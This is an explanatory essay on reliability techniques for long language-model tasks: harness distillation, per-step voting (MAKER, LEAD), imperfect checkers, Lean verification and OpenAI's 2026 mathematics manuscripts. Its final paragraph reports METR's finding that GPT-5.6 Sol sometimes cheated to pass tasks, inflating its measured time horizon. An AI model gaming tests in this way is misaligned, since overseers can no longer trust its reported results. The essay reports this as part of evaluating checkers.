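First, a short chain of reasoning doesn't let the student solve anything outside TC⁰. If the student can use k different tokens and writes c log₂ n of them for a map of size n, there are about n^(c log₂ k) possible texts, which is polynomial in n. A circuit could check all of these texts at once, using a separate part for each, and accept if any text is valid and ends in "yes". This adds only two layers, so the circuit is still in TC⁰.

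Second, the street problem is as hard as any problem in NL, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to make lucky guesses. If the student could solve the street problem, every problem in NL would also be in TC⁰. Most experts believe that some problems in NL are not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it, so the result depends on that assumption.

The theorem shows that as maps grow without limit, the student must fail on some of them. It doesn't give the size at which failures begin or show that they are common. A map with 1,000 junctions takes about a million bits to describe, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so for a map this size the theorem applies to students whose reasoning is some fixed multiple of 20 tokens. Today's reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens. A model that writes enough can carry out the harness's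 search itself by keeping the list of junctions in its text, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

The theorem also doesn't concern error correction, since the model in it never makes a mistake about a street. The harness provides a memory and an order of work, which would help even a perfectly reliable model that had too few steps to think in. The student models in the puzzle experiments wrote out long records of their search, so the theorem may not explain why they failed. Perhaps such small networks can't carry out a long procedure without making mistakes.

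The result is most relevant where the records are too long for a model to absorb. The researchers then tested a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a harness that writes many solutions to a competition problem and merges them in stages. With 85 calls to the model, the harness solved 43.6 per cent of the problems. The best students of the same size levelled off at about 36 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the model alone. A student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. For a stronger model that writes mathematical proofs, only one version of the harness clearly helped, and it produced records of about 1.4 million tokens, over five times what the model can read at once.

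All these students learned by imitation. The SCoRe experiments suggest that imitation is a poor way to learn correction, and Gai's team didn't try reinforcement learning.

### Harness-Zero

A month earlier, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Harness-Zero* that they had absorbed whole harnesses into a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B. They used three kinds of work: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated phone and computer apps, and working out which ingredients would produce a given chemical. Each had a specialised harness with its own tools, rules and written advice. They wanted the model to do as well in a bare harness with only a command line.

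Recordings from the specialised harness were useless for this because they were full of calls to tools that the bare harness lacks. So the researchers had the student work in the bare harness while a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed each action before it took effect, with access to the specialised harness's advice. The stronger model let sound actions through and made the smallest correction needed to the others, written as something the student could have typed itself. The student then trained on the corrected runs. This resembles DAgger, since the expert's advice concerns situations that the student helped create.

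| Set-up | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, bare harness | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Original model, specialised harness | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained model, bare harness | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |

Without the specialised harness, the trained models (one for each kind of work) scored nearly twice as high as the original model. They also scored slightly higher than the original model did with the harness. That small lead could easily be luck, since each kind of work had at most 100 test items and was run only once, but the near-doubling is far too large to be luck. A single model trained on all three kinds of work averaged 35.8 per cent.

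On the chemistry task, the student evidently learned more from examples of how to work than from examples of right answers. Training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own solutions left its score unchanged at 12 per cent. Training on Sol's runs in the specialised harness lowered it to 3 per cent, because the student kept trying to use tools it didn't have. When Sol corrected the student using the answer key, 98.6 per cent of the recorded runs succeeded, but training on them raised the student's score only to 15 per cent. When Sol used the harness's advice and no answers, only 59.4 per cent of the runs succeeded, but the student scored 30 per cent.

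Many of the habits that the trained model learned are forms of error correction. The researchers identified 28 behaviours that the original model showed only in the specialised harness. The trained model showed them in 82 per cent of the relevant cases on average. It reopened a spreadsheet after saving it in all 17 relevant cases, but read back the changes it had made in an app in only 6 of 12.

The Harness-Zero results are consistent with the theorem, because the students kept a loop and a command line, so they could act many times, run programs and read the results. Training taught the students the harness's procedures, but the machinery stayed outside the model. The students fell short where the specialised harness had supplied more than procedures. In chemistry, that harness also provided knowledge of reactions and a working program to validate answers, and the student without it stayed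 8 points behind. Ye and colleagues accept that their method doesn't remove the need for a harness, and that some of its functions, such as managing what the model has in its context, are hard to express as actions for a student to copy.

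## How far do small steps and voting carry an unreliable model?

A developer who can't train a better model can still run the same one several times and compare the answers. Engineers had this idea in the days of early computers, which contained thousands of vacuum tubes that kept failing.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. He first considered what happens if the failures go uncorrected. Suppose a circuit stores a yes or a no by passing it round a loop, and flips it by mistake on 1 per cent of the passes. After 100 passes, the stored answer is right only 57 per cent of the time. Gács (1986) later wrote that information held anywhere during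 a computation decays, so the machine has to maintain it actively.

Von Neumann's remedy was a vote. Three copies of a circuit compute the same thing, and one more part outputs the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the part that takes the vote fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Here 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. With ε at 1 per cent, one vote cuts an error rate of 10 per cent to 3.7 per cent, another cuts it to 1.4 per cent, and further votes bring it close to 1 per cent. It can't go below 1 per cent, because the last part to act still fails that often. But if ε is one-sixth or more, repeated voting drives the error rate up to 50 per cent, which makes the output worthless.

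The limit of one-sixth applies to the most favourable arrangement. Von Neumann's proof for circuits in general required parts that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time, and its design roughly tripled the number of parts for every step in the calculation. At 160 steps, the machine would need more parts than he thought there were electrons in the universe. He therefore proposed a second design, *multiplexing*, which replaces each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. This design tolerates parts that fail up to 1.07 per cent of the time. If they fail 0.5 per cent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives a bad signal in about 3 per cent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 does so a few times in ten billion. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles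 of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which was not feasible in 1952.

These results assume that every part fails at the same fixed rate, regardless of the other parts. Von Neumann called this assumption unrealistic but did not analyze the harder case. He did recognize that a wrong signal could return to the part that produced it, so his design shuffles the wires in each bundle between operations. Without the shuffling, the machine "remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them", which sounds a lot like self-conditioning.

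With language models, unlike vacuum tubes, an ordinary program counts the votes and practically never miscounts, so ε drops out of the formula and voting helps whenever each copy is right more than half the time. But the copies all have the same parameters, so they are much more likely than separate tubes to fail together.

### One step per call

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave a system called MAKER a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made every move correctly. The reasoning models in Apple's experiments had broken down on far smaller puzzles.

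MAKER's harness calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a procedure for choosing moves, the previous move, and the current position of the discs. The model replies with one move and the resulting position, which the harness copies into the next prompt. The prompt includes nothing else from the game, so old mistakes and reasoning can't distract the model. This may be why voting worked much better here than in the running-total experiment by Sinha's team, where earlier turns stayed in the context and voting barely helped.

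For each move, the harness keeps sampling replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

Before counting a reply, the harness checks it for *red flags* and discards it if it runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model was often confused when it produced such replies, so the harness doesn't try to recover a move from a badly formatted one, as a developer normally would. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter replies.

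In one of the long replies, the model considered moving disc 2 although disc 1 was on top of it. It therefore counted three legal moves, when under the procedure there should have been only one. It kept rechecking the position ("Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think") until it ran out of tokens. In a model trained to reason, "wait" often comes before a successful correction. This model had no such training, and on a step this easy, repeated doubts were a good reason to discard the reply and ask again.

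### The arithmetic of the vote

Suppose that a reply is right with probability p and, as the worst case, that all wrong replies agree with one another. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If you turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one, you get a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. Every winning sequence has a losing twin of this kind, so the vote picks the right answer with probability

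p_sub = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A task of s steps then succeeds with probability p_sub^s. For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc puzzle, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | 10% error per reply | 1% error per reply | 0.1% error per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0 | about 0 | 35% |
| 3 | about 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 0 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

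At 99 per cent accuracy per step, raising k from 3 to 4 increases the chance of a perfect game from 34 to 99 per cent. By the earlier horizon formula, voting with k = 3 corrects 99.99 per cent of the errors and lengthens the 50 per cent horizon from 69 steps to about 670,000.

At this accuracy, requiring one more vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead, k, therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The harness needs about k/(2p − 1) votes per step on average, or 4.1 when k is 4, and it can collect most of them at the same time. Going from a million steps to a hundred million raises k from 4 to 5, so it takes 125 times as many votes (100 times the steps and 1.25 times the votes per step).

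Small steps are what keep this cheap. If each call has to make m moves in a row, the total cost is roughly

c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

where c is the cost of generating one move. The term p^(m−1) shrinks exponentially as m grows. At 99 per cent accuracy, asking for 100 moves per call makes the whole job about 2.7 times as expensive, and asking for 1,000 makes it about 23,000 times as expensive, apart from a small saving because there are fewer votes to win. A run of 1,000 moves is entirely right only about four times in 100,000, and the faulty runs go wrong in different places, so two replies almost never match.

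### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of moves to see which would finish the puzzle most cheaply. Among the commercial models, they picked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes but would have cost far more. They estimated that the million calls needed to finish the puzzle with an expensive reasoning model would cost more than using gpt-4.1-mini with voting, even if the reasoning model made no mistakes.

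They set k to 3, so every move took at least three calls and the whole game took more than three million. MAKER finished without a wrong move. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the formula predicts, and nearly all the cost came from those first rounds.

Before the full run, the researchers checked whether the model tends to repeat its mistakes. They ran it twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move came out wrong both times. This is reassuring about errors in general, but it can't rule out rare moves that the model tends to get wrong. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would contain around ten mistakes, and two sets of ten scattered among 10,000 moves would hardly ever overlap. The sample would also miss any particular one of the million moves 99 times in 100.

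Some moves in the full game were especially error-prone. If all moves had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of them. They were both wrong on many more when the researchers allowed long replies and repaired the badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies reduced that number, which mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The right move was to put disc 2 on disc 13. In the wrong replies, the model read one peg's list of discs from the wrong end, so it treated disc 14 as the top disc and put disc 13 on it. Some replies wrote disc 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. The harness counted these as different answers, which split the wrong votes. The right answer's lead grew with extra samples taken afterwards, so it would probably have won anyway. Meyerson and colleagues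 found no reason why this move was so much harder than the others.

### What MAKER didn't have to do

The prompt gave the model a procedure for solving the puzzle: if the last move wasn't of disc 1, move disc 1 one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve disc 1. The researchers supplied the procedure so they could test whether a model can carry out instructions for a very long time, separately from whether it can come up with a plan. They note that models often suggest this procedure when asked. But MAKER as they ran it never had to find a plan, notice that a plan was failing or change to another one.

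They also defined the steps in advance. A Hanoi position fits into three short lists, which contain all the information the next call needs. Each step has exactly one right answer, and the harness can check whether two answers match by comparing them character by character. Voting requires all of these conditions, and most tasks meet few of them.

The format check also tested the answer itself, because it rejected any reply whose position didn't contain each of the 20 discs exactly once. Somebody had to write that test for this puzzle. By the standard set at the beginning, the loop and the voting are simple and general, but the procedure, the choice of steps and this test contain human knowledge of the task. The run is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests for the claim that models need only a simple, general harness.

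A few lines of code also solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly, and language models can write that code, so a sensible agent with access to a computer would never solve the puzzle this way. The researchers reply, fairly, that they wanted a task whose length they could control, not the solution. The method would be useful on long tasks where every step needs a language model's judgment, but the run didn't include any such steps.

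Meyerson and colleagues conclude more broadly that today's models already have nearly all the raw intelligence needed, and that splitting up work offers an alternative to building ever larger ones. They have shown this only for carrying out a known procedure. They admit that extending it to other work depends on whether important problems can be broken into steps small enough for a model to get right, and on whether anyone can find those steps with reasonable resources.

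### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting favours the most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, increasing k makes failure more likely. If a step's right answer comes up only 40 per cent of the time and the other replies all agree on the same wrong answer, the formula for p_sub gives a vote with k = 3 a 23 per cent chance of being right, and a vote with k = 10 a chance of less than 2 per cent.

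Very few such steps are enough to ruin a long task. Suppose that on average one step in a million is like this and every other step is easy. The 20-disc puzzle has slightly more than a million moves, so the probability that it contains no such step is e^(−1.05), or 35 per cent. As k grows, the chance of a perfect game levels off at about that figure. Measuring the model's average accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because one bad step in a million doesn't change the average noticeably.

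Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so such correlated errors are probably far more common than one in a million on real work.

To make the errors less alike, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, adding noise to it, or using different models. Rewording might well have helped with move 10,241, where the model could evidently read the list correctly but sometimes didn't. It won't help when the model misunderstands every version of the prompt in the same way.

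### LEAD and the cost of cutting too finely

Combining single steps with voting failed on a puzzle of only 195 moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, used Checkers Jumping, in which n red pieces and n blue pieces in a row must swap sides by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one piece of the other colour. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the MAKER experiment, the prompt contained a winning strategy and the models had no tools.

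The researchers compared three ways of running a model without voting. The model could write out the whole solution at once, write as much as it could and then restart from the position it had reached, or make one move per call. One move per call generally worked best, and the researchers conclude that breaking up the task is necessary. That conclusion is a little strong, since GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger puzzles.

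Voting on each move worked well for the Towers of Hanoi, where o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent on any move in the puzzles tested, which had up to 12 discs. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost free of error, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. Pushkin and Abbé call the result a *no-recovery bottleneck*. Each call receives only the current position, so once a wrong position wins the vote, later calls have no earlier positions to check it against.

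Their remedy, LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition), gives the model a little more context. For each move, the harness first gets n separate one-move answers from the model and accepts the answer if they all agree. Otherwise, it has the model write out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. Each remaining sequence contains an answer for the current move, and the harness keeps collecting these answers until one leads by three votes.

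Starting earlier helps because a move that is hard at the start of a reply can be easy when it follows other moves. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of the 15-piece puzzle right 50 per cent of the time when its sequence began with that move, 74 per cent when it began one move earlier, and 100 per cent when it began two moves earlier.

| Model | Pieces per side | Moves | One move per call, with voting | LEAD |
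|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 always solved the puzzle with 14 pieces per side, never with 15, and nearly always with 16. Random errors at a steady rate can't produce this pattern, because success would fall smoothly as the puzzle got longer. One or two moves in the 15-piece puzzle that the model can't get right would easily explain it.

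Most of LEAD's benefit came from combining sequences with different starting points. Without that, o4-mini's success rate at 13 pieces fell from 76 per cent to zero. The rate was 28 per cent when the sequences stopped at the current move instead of looking ahead, and 52 per cent when the harness kept sequences that contradicted earlier moves.

LEAD uses a lot of tokens. At 13 pieces, o4-mini used about 7 million per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. At 17 pieces, GPT-5.2 used 43.5 million, or about 135,000 per move. Part of the reason is that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of one-move answers from 17 to 70 for this puzzle. With 17, the answers sometimes all agreed on a wrong move, and the harness accepted it without further checks. If 90 per cent of replies contain the same mistake, all 17 will contain it about one time in six. Pushkin and Abbé made the change after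 looking at which moves the model got wrong, which would be harder to do on a new task with no answer key.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to MAKER, because its voting had no red flags. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red flags would catch mistakes that a model makes consistently, but on the hardest moves they examined, the usual mistake was to drop or add a piece while copying a long row of identical ones. This leaves a board of the wrong length, which a check like MAKER's count of the discs would reject. If three-quarters of the replies have the wrong length, discarding them means four calls for each usable vote, which is a small number by LEAD's standards. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces to help the model keep track of them, but left this for later work.

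So the two experiments' results conflict less than they seem to about what limits a long task. MAKER got through a million moves because the wrong answer was never the most likely one, while plain voting failed within 200 moves because the wrong answer was the most likely one on at least one move. You can't tell from a task's length whether it will include such a move.

The hard moves also differed a lot between models. This supports the suggestion to let different models vote, since a move that one model nearly always gets wrong may be easy for another. Having different models vote would help less with mistakes that they all learn from similar training text.

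### Jobs that nobody has divided into steps

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at having the model find the steps itself, using the multiplication of two five-digit or six-digit numbers as the task. One call proposes a way to split the problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the answers. The harness splits each part again until it reaches a set depth or the parts are simple enough to solve directly. Proposed splits seldom match word for word, so the harness can't count identical answers. Instead, it collects 2k − 1 proposals and uses further calls to the model to vote on the best one.

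With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, success rose with k, to 100 per cent for five-digit numbers and 95 per cent for six-digit numbers. These experiments, which the researchers call preliminary, show that voting can help a model choose how to divide up a problem. But schools teach children how to divide up long multiplication, and the final answer is a single number.

Voting would be harder to use for an overhaul of the hotel's booking system, because almost any edit can be written correctly in many ways. Suppose the model writes a correct edit 90 per cent of the time, split evenly among 30 forms, and makes one particular mistake 5 per cent of the time. Each correct form then gets 3 per cent of the votes, and the mistake wins with 5 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model decide which answers are equivalent, but that model can be wrong too. Some coding systems run the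 candidate programs and vote on their outputs, which avoids the problem when there are outputs to compare.

The edits also depend on one another, which can help to find mistakes. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) analyse such jobs with the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover damaged digital messages. In their model, each part of a job is either right or wrong, and each check tests a small group of parts together, which passes only if every part is right. When a group fails, the check can identify the faulty part only if other evidence has already cleared the rest. For example, if a group of three edits fails and two have been cleared, the third must be at fault, but if only one has been cleared, the fault could be in either of the other two.

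The result of one check can settle another, so the agents may resolve more parts with each round of messages. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik derive how many parts will remain unresolved in a large job. They also describe clusters of parts that further rounds cannot resolve, because every check involving those parts has too many unknowns. Adding a few checks that link these parts to others can make them resolvable, but repeating the old checks does not help.

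Their theory applies to agents that sometimes fail to answer, checks that time out and messages that get lost. It assumes that any answer an agent gives is correct, and it leaves out failures that occur together. It is therefore a good description of a proof-checking program that occasionally runs out of time, but a poor one of several copies of a language model with the same wrong idea. If every copy of the hotel's agent counts the day of departure as a night, their edits will agree with each other, and the hotel will charge guests for a night they didn't stay.

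## What does an outside checker add, and when does it mislead?

The hotel could catch that mistake with one test, which checks that a guest who arrives on Monday and leaves on Wednesday pays for two nights. The test would reject all the edits that agree with each other, because it compares them with what the hotel wants. A checker can also pick out a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, which a vote would never do.

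### Having a right answer and finding it

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, and *selection* is picking that attempt out from the wrong ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran models up to 10,000 times on the same problem to measure how large the gap between the two can be.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from public software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, at least one repair passed the tests for 56 per cent of the bugs, compared with 43 per cent for the best single-attempt system at the time. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6 per cent of the bugs for about $11 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o fixed 24 per cent for $39.

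Coverage usually rose smoothly enough to forecast. After k attempts it was roughly

c = exp(a × k^b)

with a and b fitted to each model and task, although the fit was looser than for the scaling laws in training.

Selecting the right answer was much harder without an automatic checker. On the MATH problems, Llama-3-8B's coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, by scores from a second network trained to rate answers, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent correct.

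The coverage figures can also mislead. On MATH, an attempt counts as right if its final answer is right, and many of those answers are small whole numbers. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solves 0.27 per cent of the problems in one attempt and 57 per cent when given 10,000, and a good part of that gain must be lucky guessing. Luck doesn't explain everything, since Brown's team read 105 pieces of reasoning behind Llama-3-8B's right answers to easier problems and found over 90 per cent of them sound. The 56 per cent on SWE-bench Lite needs care for a different reason, which is that the same tests picked the winning repair and scored it. A hotel that has just discovered a bug in its software doesn't have those tests yet.

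All these models are long out of date, and current ones fix many more bugs at the first attempt. The gap between coverage and selection now appears on harder problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematics problems it had given to an unreleased model. Open problems have no answer key, so the value of the results depends on telling the right proofs from the wrong ones.

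### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Suppose that an attempt is right with probability q. The checker accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. For example, an agent might repair the month-end bug only for January, and a test that tries only 31 January would accept the repair. The share of accepted answers that are right is

qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

Suppose a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and we use it with both a weak model and a strong one.

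| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one attempt | 5% | 60% |
| Right and accepted | 4.5% | 54% |
| Wrong and accepted | 4.75% | 2% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 49% | 96% |

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so extra attempts don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. The weak model gets an answer accepted 62 per cent of the time with ten attempts and 99 per cent of the time with fifty, but about half of the accepted answers are wrong in both cases. The strong model is right more often than that with one attempt and no checker.

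The checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 18 here. This raises the weak model's odds from 1:19 to 18:19 and the strong model's from 3:2 to 27:1. For 99 per cent of accepted answers to be right, the strong model needs a checker that accepts at most one in 73 wrong answers, while the weak model needs one that accepts at most one in about 2,100.

This also gives a value for r, the share of errors repaired, in the earlier horizon formula. The earlier agent makes 200 edits with 99 per cent accuracy. If the harness applies this checker to every edit and has the agent retry each one until it passes, 0.056 per cent of the accepted edits are wrong, and the chance of finishing the overhaul correctly rises from 13 to 89 per cent. So a mediocre checker can greatly improve the results of a model that is already accurate. The calculation assumes that the checker is equally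 likely to miss any mistake, which the next experiment shows is too generous.

### Resampling against incomplete tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Both come with a few tests per exercise, and other researchers had since written much more thorough ones. Stroebl's team used the original tests as the checker and the thorough tests to see which accepted programs were correct.

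Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. The formula predicts this even if the tests miss the same share of every model's wrong programs, because weaker models write more wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models' programs are also more fragile. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried.

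The mistakes that the original tests missed were ordinary. In one exercise, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The researchers then penalized such mistakes, giving one point for a right program, deducting points for a wrong one that passed, and giving nothing if no program passed. With a deduction of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though extra attempts carried no penalty, and with a large enough deduction it was zero.

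According to the formula, extra attempts at one exercise don't change the share of right answers. Across a mixture of exercises they lower it, because the model solves the easy ones in its first few attempts and the later attempts all go to the hard ones, where q is small. The share fell quickly for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

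Much of the effect came from a minority of exercises with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling, but they would remove it only if f fell to zero.

### How Lean checks a proof

Formal proof comes closest to that. A mathematician may have to spend hours on every line of a stranger's proof before she knows whether it holds. If the stranger had written it in a suitable computer language, a program called a *proof assistant* could check the logic for her, as a mathematician explains in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

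Lean is a widely used proof assistant. The user states the theorem in Lean's language and gives the proof as a series of commands, which Lean expands into a complete derivation. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows, by a fixed set of rules, from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. If one step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

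Lean rejects many proofs whose idea is sound, because the author left out a step that a human reader would fill in. So t can be low, which means more attempts are needed before a proof is accepted. But f is almost zero, and when f is zero the formula gives 100 per cent for any q above zero. An accepted proof can then be trusted even if it comes from a weak model. An author can still get around the check by adding an axiom that assumes what needs proving, or by marking a gap with the placeholder "sorry", but Lean will report both on request.

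In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model suggested the next steps of a proof, a search followed the promising ones, and the proof checker Lean rejected any invalid step. DeepMind also trained the model on the proofs Lean accepted. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, although it needed up to three days for some of them.

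People had first translated those problems into Lean by hand, a step that Lean can't check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians meant. It's easy to make mistakes here. For the natural numbers, for instance, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because they include no negative numbers. A person or model that doesn't account for this can produce a valid proof of a statement that differs from the intended one.

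### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by its unreleased model. According to the company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in a guide to the release, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

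A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The wrong sign was in one manuscript and invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. Press accounts disagree about who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an audit by OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

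Errors can accumulate across papers as they do across the steps of a task. The release includes a claimed solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, a famous problem about equations in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three proofs had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 73 per cent.

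The paper on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, takes 199 pages to show that the function has no zeros in a certain region. The formal statement in its Lean proof is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's public library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery. An outsider has also repeated the Lean check. An expert who wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore read the formal statement instead of the whole paper.

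Somebody still has to read those lines for every result. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and supplied a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is still proved, but Lean hasn't checked the paper's argument, which is the one people are trying to learn from.

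There seems to be no independent review of the whole collection yet. Infobae reported in late November that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean.

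Lean doesn't check whether a result is worth having or whether a paper credits earlier work. OpenAI had released ten other results in August, and experts complained that two of the most exciting used existing ideas without properly citing them, according to Scientific American.

### When the checker is another model

A second language model could judge the proofs of the unformalised results. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes trying this with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model labelled at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" and wrote that nobody should cite it without a full expert audit. It takes an expert to find out whether that rejection was correct.

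OpenAI had run into the same difficulty in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems meant to test whether AI could produce checkable proofs. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts had commented, the company thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably right. One attempt it had earlier been confident in turned out to be wrong.

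A model used as a checker has an f and a t like any other checker, so the formula applies to it. But its f may be especially high for mistakes it shares with the model that wrote the proofs.

### Software tests err in both directions

Most checkers of practical work are more like HumanEval's tests than like Lean. Developers have for years compared coding models using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs. OpenAI audited 138 of these bugs that models often failed to fix, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 bugs, or a sixth of the whole set.

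In the formula, a low t only means that more attempts are needed. But if a test accepts only one of several correct outputs, t is zero for a model that always gives another, and more attempts won't help. Brown and colleagues found many such tests in a set of programming-contest problems, where 35 of the 122 problems they could examine had tests that failed solutions listed as correct. Repeated attempts at such a problem select whatever output happens to match the test. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench problems. A model that has memorized the official fix can pass a faulty test that a good programmer would fail.

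Some tests can pass and fail the same code on different runs. Brown's team found such tests in 11.3 per cent of SWE-bench Lite problems. If the hotel's harness keeps retrying until such a test passes, it will eventually accept a bad repair by luck.

False acceptance gets worse when a model looks for ways to pass without doing the work. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. That 24-fold difference is more than four doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's recent rate of one doubling every three and a half months. METR didn't regard these figures as robust.

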